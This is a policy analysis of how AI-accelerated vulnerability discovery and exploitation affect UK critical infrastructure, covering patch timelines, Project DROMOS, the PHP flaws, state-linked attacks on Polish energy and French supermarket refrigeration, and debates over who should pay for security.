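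Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. He suggested that organisations start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judge any automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

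The review and Chismon can both be right, because the review is about how much control defenders have and Chismon is writing about how quickly they can safely use it. A company may be fully able to fix a flaw and still take a month to do so.

### From discovery to installation

Someone who discovers a flaw usually reports it privately to the product's maker, who writes a patch and publishes it for owners to install, ideally before attackers exploit the flaw.

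AI has probably saved the most time in discovering flaws. New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing to work with large technology developers and cyber security agencies. Such arrangements can give software makers a head start over attackers, provided they can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them.

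**Disclosure and repair.** The maker has to check that a reported flaw is real, write a fix and make sure the fix does not break other programs. AI can draft and test fixes, but it can also produce more reports than the maker can easily handle. AISI had this problem when it used AI to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments. One model found a serious five-step attack for less than £150 in usage fees, but AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports. Analysis of source code was easy to set up but took more human time than any other approach.

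AI can help install a patch by listing the affected machines and testing it, but it cannot shorten the wait for a committee to meet or a factory to close for maintenance. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis (2026) mainly argues that an attacker using AI does not have to wait for a change advisory board, the group that approves changes to a company's systems.

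AI makes it quicker to work out which flaw a patch fixes. In May 2025, when the delay between disclosure and exploitation was already down to days, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. By October 2026, Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that most attackers could use AI to create a working exploit in under an hour.

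Organisations' patching times vary too much for a single figure to be very useful. Cyber Essentials has long given organisations 14 days to install updates for serious flaws. Some take far longer. The Western Isles council had left known weaknesses unfixed for at least ten months when ransomware hit it.

Suppose attackers used to need five days to exploit a newly patched flaw and now need an hour. The table shows how long three owners would be exposed.

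| Owner installs the patch after | Exposure when attackers need five days | Exposure when attackers need an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | Almost 3 days |
| 14 days | 9 days | Almost 14 days |
| 300 days | 295 days | Almost 300 days |

Faster exploitation raises the risk most for owners who patch in three days, because that used to be fast enough to keep them safe. It barely changes the risk for the slowest owners. AI that lets attackers try many more targets is a greater threat to them.

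There is also a limit to how much attackers can gain by exploiting patched flaws faster. Once they can exploit one within an hour, better AI can save them at most that hour, while an owner who takes 14 days to patch could still save nearly all of that time. Attackers could gain more by finding flaws before the makers do, because owners would have no patch to install.

### A thousand Linux fixes in a month

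Horne's figure of more than a thousand vulnerabilities patched in the Linux kernel in one month is in line with the project's own counts. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, an article on the technology site Phoronix, reports figures from a slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Every version since 7.0 has fixed more than 1,000, and version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. A new version comes out about every nine or ten weeks, so 2,000 per version would be roughly 900 a month.

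The increase is a better measure of how hard people are looking for flaws than of how much danger Linux users are in. Phoronix noted that most of the flaws were low priority, often in old or obscure drivers, the code that lets the kernel work with particular hardware. The kernel project also assigns a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security. A flaw in the driver for an obsolete network card does not matter to a modern data centre, but it could matter to a plant that still uses the card. The totals cannot show how often that happens.

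One update can contain a thousand fixes, so the owner doesn't have to install each one separately. Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to a headline by Krebs (2026), whose *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* covers the PHP case. A well-run office could install most of those fixes in one night. But skipping an update becomes riskier as the number of serious flaws it fixes grows, and owners who used to patch twice a year can no longer do so safely.

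The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to expect a wave of patches addressing decades of technical debt. "Wave" implies that the surge will pass. That is plausible if AI mostly finds old mistakes, because each one that software makers fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find, and makers can scan new code before they release it. The surge could still last a long time, since the Linux kernel alone has around 40 million lines of code.

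### The two PHP flaws

The urgent updates mentioned in AP's report on Horne's speech were for PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. On the evening of 20 October 2026, PHP's maintainers announced two critical vulnerabilities and told users to prepare for an update, which they released the next day. Until then, the existence of the flaws was public but users had no fix to install.

Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites offline. Greig reports that Nintendo suspended some services, and O'Sullivan reports that Edinburgh City Council took down its website. Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

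AI helped both to expose the flaws and to repair them. The underlying mistakes had been in PHP for decades. Wiz, one of the security companies credited with the discovery, said an attack required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that advanced AI models had made this much easier. According to Krebs, Wiz worked with PHP's developers, OpenAI and another company, Calif, before the announcement to measure the problem and check the patches.

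Attackers reacted within hours. The internet company Cloudflare detected attempts to exploit the flaws and set up filters to protect its customers. Krebs wrote that attackers were already exploiting them, but Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr told Greig that people were trying with tools they had made with AI and nobody had succeeded so far. Knott expected that to change soon. His account casts some doubt on the claim that most attackers can produce a working exploit in under an hour, at least for flaws this complicated.

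For owners of supported PHP versions, events went much as the NCSC would hope. Researchers found the flaws and the developers fixed them. Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify said an owner who knew where PHP was running could install the update in "an afternoon".

Jardim also estimated that roughly half of PHP websites run older versions, but the developers patched only version 8.2 and newer. Half of 70% is about a third of all websites. The true share without a fix is probably smaller, because suppliers of Linux systems often adapt patches for older versions of PHP. Still, the announcement left the owners of unsupported sites worse off, because attackers now knew about flaws that those owners could not patch. The owners could move to a newer version, but that may mean rewriting parts of the site, and Jardim thinks that usually nobody is looking after such sites.

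### Project DROMOS

The UK government has tried to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot, which the government then expanded into live systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* appears to describe this pilot, though it does not name the project. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used advanced models to scan source code the government had already published. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them.

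The teams could build their own tools and chose different designs. One sent each collection of code through six AI agents, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. A person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanning software, then used models to investigate the results, including whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse.

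The pilot produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 per finding. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run code on government systems. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 does not include staff time. If each finding took a specialist two hours to check, at £50 an hour, the checks would have cost £40,700, about three times as much as the models. The total would still be much less than the cost of a single serious breach.

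*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that by December the two DROMOS pilots had produced 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. If that total includes the first 407, the second pilot added 945. The government again said it had fixed all the critical flaws, and it has allocated another £24 million to expand the work. It has not broken down the total by severity or department. Some of the first 407 were weaknesses that other controls already covered, so the total is a poor measure of how exposed the government was.

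The Coordination Centre also found that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code when used within a well-designed process. This helps departments with small budgets, but it also helps criminals using open-weight models, so defenders cannot rely on having better tools. Defenders do have better access to code. The first pilot scanned public code, which attackers can scan too, but the second was due to include private code that outsiders normally can't read.

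The Centre wrote that "finding isn't the same as fixing." DROMOS was a favourable test of fixing flaws because it covered code that government departments maintain and can change themselves. A water company usually cannot read the code in a controller it bought 15 years ago, let alone rewrite it. The NCSC plans to look for flaws across critical infrastructure through a new vulnerability centre, but operators would still have to deal with what it found.

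### A web server and a control system

Suppose the same flaw affects a company's web server and a control system that runs pumps, and both makers publish a patch on the same day. Suppose also that AI makes testing and the search for affected machines ten times faster. The times in the table are invented, but the steps are typical.

| Step | Web server | Web server, with AI | Control system | Control system, with AI |
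|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the affected machines | 2 days | 0.2 days | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Wait for the supplier to approve the patch | – | – | 30 days | 30 days |
| Test the patch | 2 days | 0.2 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Wait for a planned shutdown | – | – | 120 days | 120 days |
| Install it | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 5 days | 1.4 days | 166 days | 152.5 days |

AI cuts the time to patch the web server by 72%, but the time to patch the control system by only 8%, because most of the control system's delay comes from waiting. Attackers who use AI to study the patch save the same amount of time in both cases.

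The web server is also easier to repair. The company can run two copies, update one while the other serves visitors, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. A failed update to the control system could stop the pumps, and engineers may have to visit the site to restart them. On Chismon's criteria, the web server update is a reasonable candidate for automation because it is reversible and has limited impact, while the control system update is a poor candidate.

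A head start for makers would also help the two owners unequally. The best closed models are four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones. If makers used that time to find and patch flaws, the web server's owner could benefit from almost all of it, but the control system's owner would need about five months just to install the patch, which could use up the whole lead.

All of this assumes that a patch exists, but unsupported equipment usually has none. Other software can also prevent an upgrade. Ellis gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something "older than the iPhone". AI could find many flaws in such a machine, but that would not get it replaced any sooner.

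### Defences that do not depend on a patch

Longer exposure does not always mean greater risk, because the barriers around a control system usually make it harder to reach than a public web server. Those barriers work only if the operator knows about every connection. According to O'Sullivan, Horne urged leaders to stop connecting systems to the internet unnecessarily. An operator can often remove a connection long before it can replace the machine behind it.

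One part of the NCSC's argument is stronger for control systems. A pump controller normally exchanges the same few commands with the same few machines, so acceptable behaviour is easier to define than in an office, where people open new files and websites all day. Many old controllers cannot run security software, but the operator can monitor the traffic around them, and AI can help sort the alerts. A person should usually decide how to respond, because an automatic system that cut off the controller might itself interrupt the water supply.

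Operators can also do much to counter ransomware without modifying the pumps, since many attacks affect only the office computers. Those computers mostly run supported software, so faster patching works there. The defenders' advantage is therefore more useful against the attack the NCSC predicted than against sabotage of the equipment.

That equipment may become more attractive to attackers as security improves elsewhere. A guest commentary published by RUSI argues that AI will leave some organisations exposed until defenders use the same tools to find and fix their weaknesses. The contest would then move to areas where human skill still makes a difference, such as cyber-physical operations, which use computers to affect physical equipment. An attacker would need people who understood how a particular plant worked, and a hostile state is more likely to have them than a ransomware gang.

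## Which attackers and which infrastructure are at risk

According to RUSI, Horne said in his June 2026 lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents in and around critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% of them were linked to states. Ransomware is mainly a criminal business, so the ransomware forecast for 2028 probably concerns the other quarter more than the state-linked incidents.

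Some reports got the period wrong. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) places the year's incidents between January and May and attributes all of them to states. That would mean about 40 state attacks a month, whereas Horne's figures imply 12 or 13.

### Why both claims can be true

Horne's claims cover different groups of victims. In April 2026 he told CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, that criminal threats such as ransomware were the most common risk to organisations, but that the majority of the most serious incidents came "directly or indirectly" from states (Al-Monitor, 2026). The June figure covers only infrastructure and its suppliers.

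In a made-up example, gangs carry out 1,000 attacks a year across the whole economy, 50 of them on infrastructure or its suppliers. States carry out only 200, but aim 150 of them at infrastructure. Gangs would then be responsible for 83% of all attacks but 25% of those on infrastructure. Gangs mostly attack organisations they can break into and get money from, including businesses such as furniture companies that are of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

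The 75% is also a share of the incidents the NCSC handled, which may differ from the share of all attacks. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency that looks for foreign spies, so it probably finds state intrusions that nobody else would. Horne said his teams were "regularly finding and stopping breaches, before their intent becomes clear", according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). A supplier with a routine ransomware problem may hire a private firm instead of involving the NCSC. Both effects would raise the state share. Undetected intrusions would lower it, and nobody outside the agency can tell which effect is larger.

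A count of incidents also does not measure harm. A dormant foothold in a power company's network and an attack that closes a pathology laboratory for weeks each count as one incident. In October 2025 a RUSI commentator said on *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (RUSI, 2025) that cybercrime was having the biggest impact on the UK, citing the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. Six months later Horne said that most nationally significant incidents came from states, which The Record described as a dramatic shift in their origin. Part of the difference may be a real change, but the commentator was also talking about impact, while Horne was talking about the number of incidents.

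States can also be involved in ransomware. They act either directly or through groups that The Independent describes as operating at arm's length from the authorities. The British government blamed North Korean hackers for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted the NHS in 2017. In 2024 the NCSC and its American and South Korean partners accused another North Korean group of funding its espionage with ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations. If a group like that used AI-powered malware against a British hospital, the attack could fulfil the NCSC's forecast even if no criminal gang took part.

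### What each attacker wants

**China.** Horne said in November that China was best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and highly likely intended to. In April he had called it a "peer competitor in cyberspace", according to SC Media's *China emerges as 'peer competitor in cyberspace,' UK NCSC head warns* (2026). He is most worried about preparation for a conflict. In June he said that adversaries were gaining footholds like Volt Typhoon's in British infrastructure, which they could later use "to cause mass disruption in a time of conflict". He gave no details of the British breaches. The Record noted that British intelligence has usually been more guarded than Washington about such intrusions.

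Attackers who intend to use AI in operations against infrastructure have not necessarily decided to switch anything off. A foothold is only useful to China's hackers if it lasts for years, so they have good reason to avoid the noisy AI agents the NCSC described in November. AI would probably help them more with supporting work, such as finding old equipment across hundreds of suppliers and making sense of stolen network plans. The state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 did let agents do most of the intrusion, and Anthropic caught it.

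**Russia.** Horne accused Russia of deliberately keeping its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict and of making sustained attempts to get into British military networks, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (Burrows, 2026). Two years earlier, the NCSC (2024) described destructive Russian malware in Ukraine and routine attempts to interfere with NATO countries' systems in support of the war. The aims, then, are to gather military intelligence and put pressure on Ukraine's allies without open conflict. AI suits this because it makes small operations cheaper. Twenty minor disruptions might do as much damage as one large one, while each stays too small to provoke a military response.

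**Iran.** Horne says Iran attacks the UK and targets individuals it considers a threat to the regime. AI would help most with researching those individuals and writing convincing messages in good English. The NCSC wrote in its 2025 review that Iranian activity had largely focused on the Middle East, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. If France's accusation over its supermarkets is right, it suggests that this focus has widened.

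The Straits Times notes that Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations. The denials are weak evidence, since a guilty government would issue them too. But the accusations are also hard for outsiders to check when they rest on secret intelligence.

Criminal gangs want money, and an essential service under pressure to reopen may pay quickly. But such attacks also bring unwelcome attention. In 2021 the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast shut it down after a gang's ransomware attack. American investigators then recovered most of the bitcoin the operator had paid, and the gang announced that it was closing. Some criminals may therefore avoid infrastructure.

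AI could make that restraint less effective. A gang that uses agents to try thousands of exposed servers may reach a water company without choosing it, and may not realise what it has reached. In 2022, the gang that attacked South Staffordshire Water's parent company wrongly announced that it had hacked Thames Water.

### Hacktivists, and attacks with no ransom to pay

Hacktivists attack for political reasons, often to attract publicity. The NCSC's 2025 review, as quoted by Newswav, describes pro-Moscow groups that operate outside formal state control and try to attack the UK and other NATO countries in retaliation for Western support for Ukraine and Israel.

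Horne went further in April, warning that if the UK were in or near a conflict, it would "likely face hacktivist attacks at scale", according to TechRadar's *'Hacktivist attacks at scale'*. He said their effects and sophistication would be similar to those of today's ransomware attacks, but with "no option to pay a ransom to help recover". He may have meant "likely" in its everyday sense rather than the yardstick's, but either way it applies only if the UK is in or near a conflict.

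A ransomware gang has a commercial reason to supply a working decryption key, because future victims will not pay a gang that never restores anything. A hacktivist group that wants to damage the country has no such reason and may destroy the data, leaving the victim to rely on backups and manual work. The NCSC, which helped with 337 incidents in its last reporting year, would also struggle if dozens of operators needed it in the same week.

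AI may matter more to hacktivists than to any other group. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give them no help with spreading through a network, which attackers need to do to cause damage on the scale of ransomware. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in late 2026 could do this, at least where nobody was defending the network, so Horne's scenario is more plausible now than the 2024 ratings imply.

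The NCSC's forecast does not cover attacks like this, so an operator that prepares only for extortion could be unprepared for more damaging attacks.

### The physical systems Horne named

Burrows reports that Horne listed several physical processes that depend on automation in his November speech. Horne called them "vital to modern life", a looser description than critical national infrastructure. Only some of them match one of the 13 official sectors.

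| Process | Official sector | What may fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity switching | Energy | A factory's internal supply |
| Sluice gates in water facilities | Water and wastewater | Gates on private land |
| Dam operations | Water, or energy if the dam generates power | Small private dams |
| Manufacturing lines | None of their own; some belong to chemicals, food or defence | Most factories, including car plants |
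| Heating controls | None of their own; a hospital's belong to health | Offices, shops and most homes |
| Refrigeration controls | Food, or health for blood and medicines | Most individual shops |

Manufacturing is the main gap in the UK's 13 critical infrastructure sectors. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost so much that the NCSC linked it to weak national growth, but carmakers are not in any of the sectors. A similar attack with AI-powered ransomware would do great harm without fulfilling the forecast.

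The other difficulty is that many small sites share the same equipment. If 700 supermarkets use the same controller, an attacker can disrupt them all in one night. A list of critical sites may not include any of them, because officials can reasonably decide that no single supermarket is critical.

### Poland's energy grid, December 2025

The attack on Poland came close to the sort of event people imagine when they read about AI and the power supply. CERT Polska, the national response team, reported that on 29 December 2025 intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating, and the heat stayed on. There was no power cut, though the NCSC thought one could have affected 500,000 people.

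The UK and EU member states blamed the FSB, Russia's security service, for the attack. The security company ESET had earlier attributed it, with medium confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. Both accounts point to the Russian state, so the disagreement matters more to investigators than to power station operators.

The attackers used programs that destroy data, and CERT Polska judged their purpose to be purely destructive, so this was not ransomware in the ordinary sense. AI seems to have played at most a small part. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write the destructive program used at the manufacturer, but it found ordinary weaknesses at the energy sites, including default passwords and remote access without a second login check. The case is good evidence that Russia is willing to attack a NATO country's energy supply, but not that AI makes such attacks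 succeed.

### French supermarkets, autumn 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets and warmed up the food. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cited early reports that the attack affected about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The government soon put the total at 700, according to AP's *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026). The finance minister said that France's food supplies were not at risk, but that the attack "touches the heart of our food security".

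The attackers switched on continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). They also changed the alarm settings so that staff would not notice for hours. French security services said the attack started fires in at least 15 cases, The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026) reports. Cost estimates range from several million to tens of millions of euros.

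A second wave of attacks hit around a dozen European countries on the night of 1 to 2 November, just before Horne's speech. That night somebody also reprogrammed cold rooms at three French blood service sites before staff stepped in, according to research by the security company Sekoia, reported in IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). The campaign also reached Britain, but apparently without success. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) mentions attempted attacks on meat-processing plants there.

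On 9 November, six days after the speech, France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for cyberattacks on supermarket fridges. Its foreign minister summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised European sanctions. Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026) describes the attacks as the first cyber sabotage on such a scale on French territory. Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026) reports that France also requested international arrest warrants. The Paris prosecutor's investigation targets the leader of a Guards unit called Shahid Kaveh and two deputies. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation "baseless and malicious", according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026).

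The prosecutors' public evidence includes the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, both of which a careful impostor could fake. The unit's history is more persuasive, because IntelFusions connects the unit to the hackers who broke into exposed controllers at an American water utility in 2023. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacktivist group, has also made claims about the refrigeration attacks, but a group that wants publicity can claim an attack it had nothing to do with. The foreign minister's accusation covered October, so it leaves open who carried out the November wave.

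Horne said the French attacks did not involve AI. They do not appear to have been ransomware either, since public accounts describe attackers changing settings, not locking data, and mention no demand for money. The attackers hardly needed AI. Sekoia counted about 1,700 of these refrigeration systems in France that anyone could reach from the internet, most of them running outdated software with known flaws. About half had gone offline by the afternoon of 12 October. If their owners disconnected them, it took only hours and could have been done at any time in the previous few years.

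AI could still broaden the next campaign. The attackers in France concentrated on one manufacturer's controllers, and someone had to learn how those worked. A model that can read manuals and write code for unfamiliar equipment would let the same team attack another maker's refrigerators, or heating systems and pumps, without finding a specialist in each.

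## Who should fix the weaknesses and who should pay

Operators own the old equipment, its makers decide how securely to build it and how long to support it, and the state sets rules for both. Horne's speech put most of the burden on operators. His chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has long argued that makers have too little reason to sell secure products, and several outside critics want the state to rely less on advice and more on compulsion. These positions are compatible, but they differ on who would pay. None of the measures under way in December 2026 is likely to replace many old control systems before 2028, though some could get those systems off the internet sooner.

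### What attacks cost, and who bears the cost

The case for spending more depends on what attacks cost, and the best-known figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| £14.7 billion a year, all UK organisations | An average of just over £190,000 per significant attack, scaled up to the whole economy | A 10% error in the average moves the total by almost £1.5 billion |
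| £196 million, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) | Costs the company attributed to the attack in its accounts for July to September 2025 | Leaves out profit on cars it did not build, and everyone else's losses |
| £1.9 billion, the UK economy, from the same attack | A model of the losses at JLR, its suppliers and its dealers | Depends on assumptions about how quickly production recovered |

The government published the £14.7 billion estimate in November 2025, alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The average cost per attack implies about 75,000 significant attacks a year, so most of the total comes from incidents that never make the news. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) cites the £1.9 billion estimate, which came from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades cyber attacks for insurers.

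JLR's own losses were much larger than £196 million. It lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items in that quarter, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. The attack and American tariffs both contributed to that swing. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) adds that JLR stopped production for five weeks and needed a government-backed loan package.

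The losses outside the company matter most to the dispute over responsibility. Suppose a £10 million security programme would cut the chance of a £1.9 billion attack by one percentage point. The programme would be worth £19 million to the country, but only £9.5 million to a company that would bear half the losses, so the company would sensibly decline to buy it. Appealing to the board's self-interest cannot change that decision, however well the board understands the risk.

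### Operators should spend more

Still, operators have to do most of the work themselves, because only they can find out which machines they have, which of those are connected to the internet and when each can safely be switched off. They could also have avoided many of the failures behind recent attacks at little cost, for example by changing default passwords.

The government divides responsibility in much the same way. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that the government's role was to set standards, share intelligence and provide support and guidance, but that it could not make organisations' decisions for them. He called basic security "no longer optional", but it remains optional for most companies.

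Boards may put off the spending partly because the harm builds up slowly. Politics Home's *Cyber-hacks are eroding our economy* (2026), which RUSI republished, compares cyber risk to coastal erosion rather than a tsunami. A chief executive who expects to stay for five years can leave a 20-year-old controller for a successor to replace. One possible answer is to make executives personally liable, which peers have debated, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Liability would give some legal force to Horne's warning about executives having to explain themselves, but it could also encourage them to buy whatever looks best in an inquiry.

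**Cyber Essentials.** The government's main tool for raising operators' standards is a certificate. It requires five controls:

- firewalls between the organisation's devices and the internet
- secure settings, for example no default passwords
- prompt security updates
- limits on who has access to what, especially administrators' accounts
- protection against malware

To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor checks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests. In 2025 the basic certificate cost between £320 and £600 plus VAT, depending on the organisation's size, so an infrastructure operator would spend far more on meeting the requirements than on the fee.

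Few UK organisations have a Cyber Essentials certificate. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 were for Cyber Essentials Plus. An organisation needs the basic certificate before it can get Plus, so probably closer to 46,000 organisations are certified, or about 3% of the UK's roughly 1.4 million employers.

The government's main evidence for the scheme is that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls do address the common ways attackers get in, but organisations that apply for a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, and not every incident leads to a claim. A fairer test would offer free help to randomly chosen small firms and compare their incidents with those of firms not offered it. Some of the £90 million that Jarvis announced in April, partly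 to help organisations meet the standard, could have paid for such a trial.

Larger companies can also pass the requirement down to their suppliers. More than 140 have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to making cyber security a board responsibility, joining the NCSC's free Early Warning service and requiring Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. If 140 signatories each had 500 suppliers, with no overlap, the pledge would cover 70,000 suppliers, more than the number of certificates awarded in the past year. However, the pledge is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no fine.

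Cyber Essentials would help most against the kind of attack the NCSC forecast in November, because ransomware on an operator's office computers would be enough to fulfil the forecast. The scheme does less for control systems. Its rules ban unsupported software on devices the certificate covers, but an organisation can comply by moving old machines to a separate network with no internet access and excluding that network from the certificate. A water company could therefore hold a valid certificate without replacing any controllers. Isolating the old machines would still be a real improvement, and the company could do it well before 2028. O'Sullivan reports that Horne called the scheme "the starting point for cyber security, not the end goal".

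### Software makers should answer for insecure products

Whitehouse's argument begins with the products that operators can buy. Martin quotes him as writing in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services", but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak. In 2024, he told the government's CYBERUK conference that the market did not reward companies for secure products.

Buyers can rarely judge the security of software before they buy it. If one maker sells a controller for £1,000 and another charges £1,200 because it has tested its code more thoroughly, the two controllers will look the same in a demonstration. Buyers will tend to choose the cheaper one, and the careful maker will lose sales. The government recognised this "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers" in its impact assessment for the Bill.

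Preventing a flaw is also usually cheaper than working around it. Suppose a maker could remove a flaw for £200,000 before selling a product to 2,000 operators. If it doesn't, and each operator later spends £5,000 on extra barriers, the operators spend £10 million in total, 50 times as much. An operator accused of doing "tech on the cheap" could fairly reply that its suppliers did the same and left it with the cost.

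In its Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The promise, one bullet point in a 166-page document, is the first of its kind from a British government. Ministers have not said which department will lead the work, or whether they want to let victims sue, put legal duties on makers, or both. One option is to extend the 2022 Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose basic security rules have applied to consumer smart devices since 2024. The Commons Business and Trade Committee had asked for more in November 2025, urging ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software makers binding, with penalties.

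The European Union is well ahead. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities and security incidents faster and in more detail (Woollacott, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Act's main obligations take effect in December 2027. Regulators will be able to fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. Separate EU rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, apply strict liability to software, so a person harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect.

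The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such measures because it thinks they would stifle innovation. It is harder to decide how much care the law should require, and American proposals stalled for years on that point. Experts had overlooked October's two PHP flaws for decades, so it would be harsh to call the original programmers negligent. AI weakens that defence for new software, because a large company has little excuse for not scanning its own code when government teams can scan code as cheaply as they did in Project DROMOS.

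New liability rules would do almost nothing to protect legacy control systems before 2028. A consultation in 2027 is unlikely to produce a law in force by the end of 2028, and new duties normally apply only to products sold after they begin. The Law Commission of England and Wales is separately consulting, until 14 January 2027, on whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should cover software. The Act currently covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a business's own losses, and claims expire ten years after the maker supplied the product. A water company could not use the Act to recover its losses if a 15-year-old controller failed. The EU rules could help indirectly because many makers sell the same equipment in Britain and in Europe, but mostly when operators replace what they have.

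### The state should do more than advise

Chatham House argued for a more active state in October 2025, in response to that year's Annual Review. It asked the government to pass the Bill without further delay, spend more on national cyber capabilities and expand support for smaller firms. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025), RUSI's Jarnecki wrote that the agency was doing what it could within a "limited mandate", and doubted that the UK's strategy was working fast enough.

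The government has since done part of what Chatham House asked. It introduced the Bill three weeks after the article appeared and announced new money in April and October 2026. But on 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee found that the government "appears complacent" and that the Bill's scope is limited, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans were not adequate to the threat. On 17 November, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported on a survey in which MPs warned that the country was unprepared. The National Cyber Action Plan, which ministers had promised for the summer, had not appeared when the committee reported.

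The argument for compulsion is particularly strong for utilities, because households cannot change their water company. Horne warned executives that they would have to look their customers in the eye, but that warning matters more to a retailer, whose customers can shop elsewhere.

**Scope of the Bill.** The existing 2018 regulations cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some online services. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that the Bill adds data centres above a certain size, large and medium-sized companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "large load controllers", which manage big flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Talan (2025), a consultancy, gives the example of the pathology supplier whose failure disrupted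 hospitals, and reports that the government expects the rules to cover about 1,000 more organisations.

The Bill would leave out many organisations. It would not apply to JLR, because it does not cover car manufacturing, although it might apply to a company that managed JLR's IT. It would also exclude most of the public sector. That is awkward for a government that asks others to invest, since Michael Brunton-Spall of its own Cyber Unit told the Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

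**Reporting.** Organisations covered by the Bill would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They now have 72 hours and need only report incidents that have caused harm, according to Macfarlanes' *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progresses through Parliament*. The new duty would also cover incidents that could have caused harm, so an operator that found an intruder before any pumps stopped would have to report it.

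Data centres and IT providers would also have to warn affected customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) points out that a genuine warning, which may ask people to change their passwords, can look much like a phishing message. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults, 46% had questioned whether a message they received was real.

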